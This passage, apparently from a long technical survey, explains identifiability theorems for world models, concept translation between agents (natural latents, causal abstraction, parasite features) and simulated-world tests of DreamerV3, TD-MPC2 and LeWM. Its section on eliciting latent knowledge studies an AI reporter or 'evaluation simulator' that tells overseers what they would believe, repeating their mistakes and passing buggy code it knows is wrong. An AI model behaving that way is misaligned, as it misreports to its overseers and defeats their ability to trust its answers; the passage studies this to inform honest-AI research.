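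Nobody knows the true latents of natural photographs, so the researchers used ImageNet-X, in which people have marked 17 factors such as pose, background and colour. They trained a linear probe to detect each factor. Averaged over the nine factors with enough examples, accuracy was 67.7% for LeJEPA, compared with 62.8% for iBOT and 58.9% for DINO, two other label-free methods trained on the same images. Guessing would give 50%, and an untrained network of the same design gave 54.5%.

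This result is compatible with the theorem but weak evidence for it. LeJEPA reached only about 60% on pose and background. The researchers also cut every representation to 64 dimensions, which discarded more from DINO and iBOT. A factor that people can mark in a photograph may not be one of the latent variables that generated it, so a higher probe score may have other causes.

### The cup and the knife

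Even a perfect LeJEPA representation leaves the rotation Q unknown. *DSReg* gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving the knife beside it. Let c and k be the positions of the cup and the knife, measured from left to right, and suppose that training has produced

z₁ = (c + k)/√2,  z₂ = (k − c)/√2.

A plan that lowers z₁ by 1 and keeps z₂ fixed moves both objects 0.71 units to the left. To move only the cup by one unit, the robot must lower z₁ by 0.71 and raise z₂ by 0.71. An engineer with labelled frames could use a linear probe to find this combination. Without labels, more frames of the same kind will not help her find it, even in their original order, because a rotation also preserves the distances between successive representations.

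DSReg looks for the missing information in the pixels. The *dependency footprint* of a latent variable is the set of observed variables that it ever affects. In a six-pixel image, the cup's position might affect pixels 1 to 3 and the knife's position pixels 4 to 6, so the two footprints total six pixels. The mixed variables z₁ and z₂ each affect all six pixels, so their footprints total twelve. The rotation that separates the cup from the knife gives the smallest total.

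To apply the method, an engineer freezes a trained encoder and rescales its output so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance 1. For each of a number of sample frames, she gathers the frames with the most similar representations and uses linear regression to estimate how every pixel responds to every coordinate. A search then finds the rotation that makes these responses sparsest. Estimated responses are never exactly zero, so the search minimises the sum of their absolute values instead of the number of nonzero responses. The method needs no decoder, but the regressions do use the pixels.

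The theorem behind the method starts from z = Qs and adds two conditions. *Structural Diversity* requires that no two latents have the same footprint. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another, as when a lamp brightens the whole image and a cup affects three pixels. The second condition rules out coincidences in which the effects of several latents on a pixel cancel in the same proportions in every state. If both conditions hold, the sparsest rotation recovers every latent up to order and sign.

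The proof compares a mixed solution with an unmixed one. Without cancellation, a mixed coordinate affects every pixel that any of its latents affects. Because a rotation is invertible, we can replace each mixed coordinate with one of its own latents, using a different latent each time. No replacement enlarges the footprint, which is the set of pixels affected. The coordinate replaced by the latent with the smallest footprint also contained another latent, whose footprint is different and at least as large. That other footprint must include a pixel outside the smallest one, so at least one footprint shrinks and the mixed solution was not the sparsest.

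The experimental results closely matched the theorem. With encoders trained on rendered images, the method separated the latents about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. Techniques that use only the distribution of the representation, such as principal component analysis, left the latents mixed. When two latents had identical footprints, the method found the plane that contained both but not the individual axes. It also improved results on all six tests of practical use, which included changing one property of an image and controlling a system through a few variables.

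It is less clear how often the theorem applies to real cameras. The cart-pole seems to meet Structural Diversity, since moving the cart changes the pixels of both the cart and the pole, while tilting the pole doesn't change the pixels of the cart's wheels. A single moving cup appears to be a counterexample to the suggestion in *DSReg* that the real world might not produce identical footprints at all, because the cup's horizontal and vertical positions in the image both affect every pixel it can cover. A cup and a knife that can each lie anywhere on the table have the same problem.

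Preprocessing can help. For example, averaging the brightness of each column of pixels gives values that change when the cup moves sideways but hardly change when it moves up. The experiments allowed a fixed preprocessing step chosen in advance, but the engineer has to know something about the scene to choose a good one. All the test data were simulated or rendered, so we don't yet know how the method performs on a physical robot.

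### What actions add

*I Act Therefore I Am* proves that a robot's actions can also separate the latents if they change the dynamics in enough different ways. In its model, each quantity's next value may depend on several current quantities and on the action, plus independent noise. The pole's angle can therefore depend on its angular velocity, which the LeJEPA theorem does not allow. The training objective rewards accurate probabilities for the next representation, and a second term keeps the representation from discarding information.

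For d latent quantities, the theorem requires 2d + 1 suitable actions. Given the current state and the action, the true quantities vary independently, so the logarithm of their joint probability is a sum of separate terms, one for each quantity. A representation that mixed the quantities would have to preserve this form under every action. Comparing each of the other 2d actions with the first gives an equation that the mixing must satisfy, and if these equations are independent, the only solution is no mixing. The learned representation therefore recovers each quantity up to order and an unknown scale.

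The cart-pole has four quantities, so the theorem would require nine actions, but a controller that can only push left or right with a fixed force has two. If the noise is Gaussian, the condition can hold only if actions also change the size of the random fluctuations in every quantity, as well as the average outcome. A harder push accelerates the cart more, but there is no obvious reason it would make the pole's movement noisier.

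A-JEPA, the method built on this theorem, did well on artificial data that met the theorem's conditions. The average correlation between each true quantity and its matching coordinate rose from 0.857 with five distinct actions to 0.959 with fifty. It fell when actions changed only the averages or only the noise. In four simulated visual environments, A-JEPA matched individual quantities better than two earlier JEPA world models did. The grades of identifiability can be far apart. In the OGB environment, for example, a nonlinear decoder recovered the state almost completely from the representation of PLDM, one of the earlier models (R² = 0.989), but PLDM's individual coordinates had an average correlation of only 0.485 with the true quantities.

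The researchers also trained A-JEPA on recordings of three kinds of robot and tested it on two others. Over 20 steps, its predictions stayed close to its own encoder's output for the later frames (R² above 0.90). This is encouraging for transfer between robots, but the score does not measure how well the model predicts any true physical quantity.

Planning also requires a model of what each action does. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, study worlds of the form

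s<sub>t+1</sub> = As<sub>t</sub> + Ba<sub>t</sub> + noise,

in which A describes how the state changes by itself, B describes the effect of the action, and all quantities are Gaussian. A cart-pole that stays close to upright behaves roughly like this. They prove that training recovers the state and both kinds of dynamics, up to one common rotation, under two conditions.

One condition of the theorem limits how much the latents can differ in predictability. Suppose the current state and action account for 90% of the variance in the next value of one latent and 70% for another. A quadratic function of the first latent can then be up to 0.9² = 81% predictable, which is more than the second latent. A representation might achieve a lower loss by encoding the first latent in two ways and leaving out the second. The theorem therefore requires the smallest of these shares to exceed the square of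 the largest. This condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since the errors in the experiments changed smoothly across the boundary.

The other condition is that actions vary even when the state is the same. If a controller always responds to a ten-degree lean with the same push, the recordings show only the combined effect of the lean and the push. Many different pairs of A and B fit such data equally well. Random variation in the pushes solves the problem in principle, but if the variation is small, the model can still have large errors. If the variation has standard deviation σ, a model with error δ on the controller's usual actions can have an error of δ/σ² on freely chosen actions, which is 100δ when σ = 0.1.

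Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. Models trained without variation predicted the results of the controller's own actions accurately but those of other actions badly. As the variation increased, planning errors almost disappeared. A low prediction error on recordings of an expert is therefore poor evidence that a model can predict what would have happened if the expert had acted differently.

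### Idealised worlds and unnamed variables

All of these results assume that the observations determine the state. For the cart-pole, x must therefore be a short series of frames, and quantities that never affect the image cannot be recovered. The identifiability theorems also describe the best possible solution with unlimited data, which trained world models do not always reach. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) begins to address this with an error bound that relates the training loss to the quality of the resulting plans.

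The main theorems also assume that the representation has as many numbers as the world has latents. Klindt and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, using an artificial world with eight latents. With four outputs, the encoder kept four dimensions of the state and dropped the rest, and R² was 0.49. With sixteen outputs, the surplus ones collapsed and R² was 0.99. But in a world with two latents, the surplus outputs encoded nonlinear functions of the true latents, which a person could mistake for additional properties of the scene. In both cases with surplus outputs, the researchers could find the true number of latents by checking how many output dimensions the encoder used in full. Ordinary scenes may not have a definite number of latents, because the number needed to describe something like a swaying curtain depends on how detailed the description is.

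The same states can also have more than one set of "true latents". For example, the position of the cart and the angle of the pole describe the same states as the position of the cart and the position of the pole's tip. A theorem guarantees recovery of whichever description meets its assumptions, and it does not apply if none does. The description that has independent Gaussian components, or distinct footprints, is unlikely to always be the one that people use.

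Finally, the recovered variables have no names. With four quantities known up to order and sign, there are 4! × 2⁴ = 384 ways to match them to "cart position", "cart velocity", "pole angle" and "angular velocity". A few labelled frames can identify the right match, but some knowledge has to come from outside the training data. Mistakes in this matching can be hard to notice. The toy ontology's rule for "falling" depends on the sign of θ × ω, so it still works if an engineer gets the signs of both θ and ω wrong. If she gets only one wrong, her display will show "falling" whenever a leaning pole is swinging back towards the vertical.

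## Theorems on translating concepts from one mind to another

When an engineer uses a few labelled frames to match her concept of "angle" to one of a network's latent variables, she is translating between the two. Researchers have tried to prove when such a translation must exist, whether between two people, two machines, or a person and a machine. One difficulty is that a concept on one side may have no counterpart on the other. Another is that the standard for a counterpart may be so loose that everything has one.

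### Quine's indeterminacy

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of a wholly unknown language. Whenever a rabbit runs past, they say "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in a rabbit's life", because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Pointing doesn't help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first she has to translate "the same". If she translates it as "belongs to the same rabbit as", the answers fit "rabbit part" just as well. Quine concluded that several translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say or do, and that no further fact makes one of them the right one.

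Models of sensor data have the same freedom. The two engineers who described the cart-pole with different axes predicted exactly the same frames, and each could compute the other's numbers. Sometimes such a translation is impossible. If two sensor readings tend to rise and fall together, one model may include a hidden common cause, while in another the first reading causes the second. Both can fit the data perfectly, but the second model contains nothing from which to compute the hidden cause.

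In practice, people do share concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have ruled out nearly all possible meanings before hearing the word. There is also some evidence that separately trained networks arrive at similar representations. Quine's argument shows that observations do not force everyone to divide the world in the same way, but it does not show how often the divisions differ, or for which concepts.

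### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

The problem becomes practical when a machine's goal depends on a concept. Suppose a programmer states the goal in terms of an ontology she understands, and the machine later adopts a more accurate one. The goal may then no longer be well defined. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). One of his examples is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. If its goal refers to the movement of atoms, and it switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it can no longer tell which states meet the goal.

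De Blanc proposed a way to transfer a goal from an old ontology to a new one. Both ontologies are models with a finite number of hidden states, and each specifies how actions change the state and the resulting sensor readings. A map φ assigns to every new state a probability distribution over the old states, and the value of the new state is the average value of the old states under that distribution. A second map runs in the opposite direction. A search program adjusts both maps so that each model simulates the other as closely as possible. For example, translating a new state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back should give about the same answer as predicting in the new model directly.

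His test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. The agent sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the map matched the new ends with the old ends, matched the new second and fourth cells with the old second and third, and split the new middle cell about evenly between those two. The right end kept its value of 1 and every other cell had a value of 0, which is what most people would expect.

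The method can assign values that nothing in the programmer's instructions supports. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would have given the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell an unsupported value of about 0.5. The search always returns some map, even if an old concept has no real counterpart in the new model. De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and actions.

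### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell look for concepts that are guaranteed to be translatable into any model of a broad class, rather than building a map between two given models. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who could be people or programs. Both divide their observations into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the readings of two sensors. They agree on the probability of every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, but each explains the observations with their own latent variables.

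Their results use two conditions on a latent variable Λ:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: each part of the observations is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

Their central theorem is that a mediator determines whatever is redundant. Suppose Bob's latent Λ<sub>B</sub> is a mediator and Alice's latent Λ<sub>A</sub> is redundant. Given any value of Λ<sub>B</sub>, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so each value of Bob's latent allows exactly one value of Alice's. Alice's latent is therefore a function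 of Bob's.

The converse explains the "only if" in Wentworth and Lorell's main result. Bob can choose any mediator, and X₁ is itself a mediator, because it gives no further information about X₂ once it is known. The same is true of X₂ with the roles swapped. For translation to be guaranteed whatever Bob chooses, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents are mediators, and under that assumption translation from Bob's latents to Alice's is guaranteed if and only if hers is natural. For someone who only wants to read one quantity out of a machine, redundancy is the condition to check. The person's concept doesn't have to explain everything the two parts have in common, as long as the machine's latents do.

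Their standard example is the temperature of a gas. If two chunks of a gas at equilibrium are some distance apart, either one is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so temperature is approximately redundant. Given the temperature, the detailed motion in one chunk carries almost no information about the detailed motion in the other, so temperature is also approximately a mediator. The speed of a single molecule is not redundant, because it can't be determined from the other chunk. This suggests a better answer for de Blanc's physicist. If its quantum model correctly predicts both chunks and explains what they have in common, temperature is approximately a function of that model's variables, whether or not any of them refers to atoms.

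The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip. If mediation fails by ε<sub>med</sub> and redundancy by ε<sub>red</sub>, the uncertainty left in Alice's latent once Bob's is known is at most

ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub>.

The worked example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Carol flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes the median of each, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Bob's latent is the bias, an exact mediator, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. Alice's latent is the median of the first batch. The second batch usually has the same median, but the two may differ if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The bias falls in that range about 6% of the time, and the median is then almost equally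 likely to be heads or tails, so the redundancy error should be about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives 0.058. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, compared with one bit when the bias is unknown.

The median is not even approximately a natural latent. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time and one that lands heads 90% of the time nearly always produce the same median, but the batches also share information that distinguishes the two coins. Bob can compute Alice's median from the bias, but Alice cannot recover the bias from the median.

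### Two readings that share no concept

Sensor readings can share plenty of information without sharing any exact concept. Let X₁ and X₂ be the readings of two thermometers in different rooms of a house, measured from their averages in units of their standard deviations. Suppose they are jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.8. The information they share is

−½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.74 bits.

A quantity is redundant if it can be computed from either reading alone, so that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Whatever the first thermometer shows, the second could still show any value, although some are unlikely. Since the first reading fixes f₁(X₁), f₂ must give that same output for almost every value of X₂. The only redundant quantities are therefore constants, and a constant cannot explain the correlation, so no exact natural latent exists. Rough substitutes also do badly here. Even the sign of the reading, which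 shows whether a room is warmer or colder than usual, agrees between the two rooms only about 80% of the time.

The consequences for translation are easy to calculate. Alice explains the readings by the temperature of the house as a whole, G, plus independent local disturbances N₁ and N₂:

X₁ = √0.8 G + √0.2 N₁,  X₂ = √0.8 G + √0.2 N₂.

Bob has no variable for the house. He treats X₁ as basic and predicts the other reading as X₂ = 0.8 X₁ + 0.6 N, where N is noise. Alice and Bob make identical predictions. Bob's best estimate of Alice's G is 0.89 X₁, which has a standard error of 0.45, and more data will not reduce this error. A person who asked Bob for "the temperature of the house" would get only an approximation of the quantity she had in mind.

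Using more sensors reduces the mismatch. If every pair of such thermometers has a correlation of 0.8, the averages of two groups of 100 have a correlation of 0.9975. A chunk of gas contains far more than 100 molecules, which is why temperature comes so close to being natural. Some mismatch still remains. If Alice rounds G coarsely, the two groups will usually agree on the rounded value, but they will also share information that the rounding discarded. If she rounds it finely, they will disagree more often. Wentworth and Lorell accept that interesting natural latents are usually approximate, so whether a concept counts as shared will often depend on how much error a person will tolerate.

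### What the agents must already agree on

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. It tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy but not small differences in their predictions, as *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a June 2024 post, showed. As a made-up example, let X₁ and X₂ be two recordings, each with two halves of a million random bits. In one theory, the recordings have identical first halves and unrelated second halves, and in the other, only the second halves are identical. Alice is almost certain of the first theory and gives the second a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, and Bob does the reverse.

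The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of difference, between Alice's and Bob's predictions is less than 50 bits, which is very little for recordings of two million bits each. Yet Alice's natural latent is the shared first half, Bob's is the shared second half, and neither latent carries any information about the other. Fifty bits could still count as a serious disagreement, since each agent gives the other's theory about one chance in 10¹⁵. Perhaps concepts should be this sensitive, because a single decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up a subject. But a person and a network will never predict camera images exactly alike, so the exact theorem does not apply to them directly.

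The agents also have to divide the observations in the same way. Suppose two cameras film the cart-pole, and let X₁ and X₂ be their frames at one moment. If both cameras have a clear view from the side, either image shows the pole's angle, so the angle is redundant. Now let X₁ and X₂ be frames from a single camera taken an hour apart. The angle is no longer redundant, because the pole has moved, but the pole's length still is. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general pattern for systems that change at random. If some feature of the state is conserved over a long period while everything else is scrambled, that feature is approximately a natural latent between the beginning and the end. Whether a concept is natural therefore depends on which parts of the world are compared. An engineer who wants "angle" to be translatable has to compare readings taken by different sensors at the same moment.

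Mediation is also hard to satisfy. A network that tracks a heavy cart but not the light pole cannot account for the pole's appearance in both cameras' frames. Its latents therefore fail the condition, and the theorem does not guarantee that anyone can read the pole's angle from them.

A natural latent is also a single variable, whereas people use many overlapping concepts at once. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* addresses this by labelling each latent variable with the set of observations it helps to explain. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* illustrates this with points in four clusters that form two groups. One latent gives the centre of each group, another the centre of each cluster, and another the shape that all the clusters share. A model scores well if, for every set of observations, the latents that contribute to it contain little more information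 than the observations themselves. If two models reach the best possible score, the latents labelled with any given set in one model are a function of the latents labelled with that set, or with larger sets containing it, in the other. Agreement between natural latents is the special case with only one latent. However, the theory needs the same kind of starting point. *Condensation and relevance* points out that the agents must already share a few "given variables", such as the readings of scientific instruments.

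### When everything translates

These theorems put no limit on how complicated a translation may be. The proof that redundancy is necessary allows Bob to use X₁ itself, a raw reading, as his latent, and Alice's temperature is still a function of it. By that standard, a video file of the cart-pole already contains the concept "angle", since some program could compute the angle from it.

The mathematician Max Newman made a general form of this objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that science gives us knowledge only of the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among things and not the nature of the things or the relations. Newman replied that any collection of things can have any structure if it has the right number of members. For example, a theory might have three states, in which "upright" leads to "leaning" and "leaning" leads to "fallen". We can define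 a relation that holds from a cup to a spoon, from the spoon to a plate, and between no other pairs. This relation exists as a list of pairs, so the three objects have the structure of the theory. If any relation is allowed, knowing the structure of the world amounts to knowing how many things are in it. Russell conceded the point in a letter.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle later used similar arguments against loose definitions of computation. If any mapping from physical states to a program's steps is enough to count as running the program, then even a wall runs a word processor, to use Searle's example. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this by adding a causal requirement that the mapping also correctly predict what would happen if someone changed one of the steps. Neural network researchers have made this idea precise under the name *causal abstraction*.

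In practice, researchers test whether a network uses a concept by swapping in values from another run. To test whether a cart-pole controller uses the pole's angle, an experimenter runs it on one scene with the pole leaning left and another with the pole leaning right. An *alignment map*, an invertible function, converts the numbers in one layer of the network into new numbers, a few of which are supposed to represent the angle. The experimenter copies those few from the second run into the first, converts the result back to the layer's original form, and lets the network finish. If the controller now pushes right, the swap has had the effect that a rule based on the angle would predict. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

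Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test cannot show which algorithm a network uses if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Under their assumptions, every algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto every network that solves the task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that no two inputs produce the same numbers in any layer, that each layer's numbers can be set to produce any output, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in the right order. The result holds roughly because a sufficiently complicated map can do the algorithm's computation itself. It can look up which input produced the current numbers, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose new numbers that make the network give that answer.

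Experiments showed that such maps can be learned, at least sometimes. In one task, a network is given two pairs of vectors and has to judge whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or in neither. With flexible nonlinear maps, Sutter and colleagues reached an accuracy of more than 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. But for one algorithm, which copies the first vector and computes the answer from it, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every map they tried, although the information it uses seemed to be present in the network. In another task, a language model has to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The maps matched a simple algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested, but they failed when the names in the test sentences were different from those in training.

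Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss concepts that a network represents nonlinearly. If they allow more flexible maps, they have no principled limit on how flexible the maps can be, and a good score no longer shows that the concept was in the network.

### Replies that restrict the map

In these experiments, linear maps at least gave a better indication of what the model had learned. On the sentence task, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the language model itself improved, whereas a flexible map was almost perfectly accurate from the start. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to count this in favour of linear representations, but admitted they could not justify the intuition formally.

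Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem and agree that a network implements an algorithm even under a contrived map, but they deny that every such implementation is explanatory. They argue that people rarely want to explain a fixed list of answers and instead want to know what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If she does this by comparing the pictures within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. An algorithm native to the system should carry over in this way, while a contrived one is unlikely to. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables found with linear maps to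 help predict how a model would behave on variants of a task.

This reply seems better because it ties the restriction to something an engineer can measure. She can fit her map for "angle" on one set of scenes and test it with another track, another camera and a longer pole. She can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If that works equally well, the map doesn't reflect anything the network learned in training. Neither test is a proof, since there will always be scenes she has not tried.

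Linearity alone is not a safe restriction. In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues, in *Parasite Features*, showed that even rotations can connect two unrelated parts of a network and make them look like one working concept. Suppose a cart-pole controller contains a number c that is −2 for a red cart and +2 for a blue one, and that has no effect on anything. Another number p sets the push, to the left if p is negative and to the right if it is positive. An experimenter who suspects that colour controls the push tries the rotated coordinates

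u = (c + p)/√2,  v = (p − c)/√2.

She takes a scene with a red cart and p = −1, and copies u from a scene with a blue cart and the same p. In the original scene v = 1/√2, and the copied value is u = 1/√2. Converting back gives p = (u + v)/√2 = 1, so the push changes from left to right. The controller appears to respond to the colour, which it actually ignores. The researchers call such a concept a *parasite feature*. They found parasite features in language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Passing the swap test is therefore necessary for a faithful translation but not sufficient.

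*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even a perfect match under interventions does not show where in the network each concept is located. To locate the concepts, researchers have to assign separate blocks of variables to separate concepts, which again raises the question of identifiability.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a good translation exists, someone still has to get the machine to use it when answering questions. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, in a 2021 report. Their main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. The system may have predicted the theft in its internal model, but the people still see the diamond in place.

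A reporter is an additional part of the system that would be trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" One possible reporter translates the system's internal state into human terms. Another predicts what a person watching the camera footage would believe and gives that as its answer. If people judge the training examples correctly, both reporters give the same answers on them and receive the same reward. Their answers differ when the camera is misleading, which is when an honest answer matters most.

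Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe both the world and the agent's beliefs about it as causal models, in which arrows show which variables affect which. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is *truthful* if Y equals y. It is *honest* if y is the value the agent considers most probable, given what it has observed. For example, a football referee who relies on an assistant's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful.

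Honesty and truthfulness usually go together in very capable agents. If an agent's observations are enough to determine the answer, and its performance is close enough to optimal, then under some technical conditions its best guess is always correct, so an answer is honest exactly when it is true. Rewarding true answers during training therefore looks like a promising way to get honesty.

An evaluator can reward an agent only for what she believes to be true. Friedl and colleagues prove that if she makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, then every agent that performs optimally is dishonest, because its best policy is to repeat her mistakes. They call such an agent an *evaluation simulator*. In their example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and overlooks a certain kind of subtle bug. An agent that maximizes her approval will label code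 with that bug as correct even when it has found the bug.

The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would be wrong in some situation outside the training data. If the training method is *indifferent* between agents that perform optimally on the training data, meaning that it might produce any of them, then it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of the honest agent. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and giving the answer that the evaluator will accept. Both lead to the same behaviour in training, so no reward can distinguish them.

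In a cart-pole example, a network answers the question "Is the pole upright?" in 1,000 scenes that an engineer can see clearly, and she marks every answer correctly. The honest network and the evaluation simulator both score 1,000 out of 1,000, and another thousand clear scenes would not distinguish them. Later, someone puts a photograph of an upright pole in front of the camera. Readings from a hinge sensor, which the network receives but the engineer cannot interpret, show that the pole has fallen. The honest network answers "no", while the simulator answers "yes".

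### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

Friedl and colleagues conclude only that training may produce a simulator, and they don't estimate how often it would. Real training methods favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. If they favoured honest translation, feedback on behaviour could work in practice, though without any guarantee. It isn't obvious that they do. Christiano and his co-authors considered penalties on a reporter's complexity and on its computing time, and for each they described circumstances in which training would still favour the simulator.

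Giving the evaluator better instruments also helps. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the planet remained a latent variable for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. An engineer who learns to read the hinge sensor can no longer be fooled by the photograph, and she can include such scenes in training. But the theorem still applies if there is any other situation where she would be mistaken.

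Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so that every question has a definite meaning for both. They leave out the problem of mismatched ontologies, but ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's own model. Bob would face this problem in the thermometer example if someone asked him about G. Natural latents and ELK thus address different parts of the problem. Wentworth and Lorell study whether a translation exists, not whether Bob will give it, while Friedl and colleagues assume that the translation exists.

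Finally, the theorem covers only feedback that depends on an agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers also provide feedback by using interpretability methods to look inside the network. The proof doesn't cover such feedback, because an honest network and a simulator that behave identically in training may still compute their answers in different ways. But looking inside the network doesn't remove the ambiguity by itself. Suppose a cart-pole network represents both the pole's true angle and the angle that the picture appears to show. If an engineer fits a probe to her own labels, using only clear scenes, the probe could end up reading either angle. To tell them apart, she needs scenes in which the picture is misleading and she knows the true angle from another source.

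## Experiments in simulated worlds whose true state is known

When a picture may be misleading, a simulator can provide the true state. It draws every frame from a state held in memory, so researchers can compare what a network has learned with the exact position and velocity of everything in the scene. They can also intervene in ways that are difficult or impossible with a physical robot, such as starting two runs from the same picture with opposite velocities, giving a network the true state instead of a frame, or scrambling the state with a function they choose.

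### Testing three world models

In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested whether three well-known world models are faithful, which requires that prediction agree with encoding and that different world states never share a representation. Two of them, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, learn a controller along with the world model and learn to predict *reward*, the score a simulator gives for doing the task well. DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct frames, but TD-MPC2 does not.

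*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeWM, a JEPA trained without reward or reconstruction. Its loss has only two terms, the prediction error and the same Gaussian penalty as in LeJEPA. LeWM encodes each frame separately as 192 numbers, and its predictor uses the last three frames. It has no controller of its own, so a search program tries many sequences of actions inside the model and picks the most promising.

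The tasks are deliberately simple. In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a hanging rod upright. In CartPole, a cart has to move so that its pole swings upright, and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. For each task, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained four copies of each model on the true states and four on camera images.

To check whether prediction agrees with encoding, they encoded the start of a run and let the model predict H steps ahead from the recorded actions alone. They then compared the prediction with what the encoder produced from the actual observations up to step H. The score is called *latent rollout consistency*, or LRC:

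LRC(H) = R²(z<sub>H</sub>, ẑ<sub>H</sub>).

R² was computed over 1,000 runs with random actions. A score of 100% means that every prediction matched the encoder's output, and 0% means that the predictions were no better than always guessing the average. If a coordinate has a variance of 4 across the runs and the mean squared error is 1, its R² is 75%.

A representation that leaves out most of the world can be easy to predict, so they also trained nonlinear probes to read each physical quantity. They express a probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled values, so a probe that scores 100% has learned nothing useful. The CartPole results were as follows:

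| Model | Input | 10-step consistency | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | true states | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | pixels | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3 | pixels and true velocities | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | true states | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | pixels | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | pixels and true velocities | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWM | true states | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWM | pixels | 96.7% | 10.2% |
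| LeWM | pixels and true velocities | 99.6% | 1.3% |

Positions were much easier to recover than velocities. Across the three tasks, probes usually recovered positions with errors between 0 and 7%, and it made little difference whether a model had learned from states or pixels. Velocity errors ranged from 3 to 22% and were consistently larger for models trained on pixels.

### Good control with a poor model

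The maximum reward on CartPole is about 1,000. When trained on true states, DreamerV3 earned 871, TD-MPC2 878 and LeWM 757. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also earned high rewards from pixels, even though their predictions soon went wrong. In one variant, TD-MPC2 received a single frame and the true velocities. It earned 865, but its consistency after 30 steps was only 5%.

TD-MPC2 can do this because it plans only three steps ahead and relies on a learned estimate of the reward after that. To see how much this estimate contributes, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that predict reward and choose actions, and planned using only the remaining predictions. On CartPole, this required looking at least 20 steps ahead. The version trained on states still earned about 900, but the version trained on pixels earned about 400. On Reacher, looking one step ahead was enough, and both versions did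 well.

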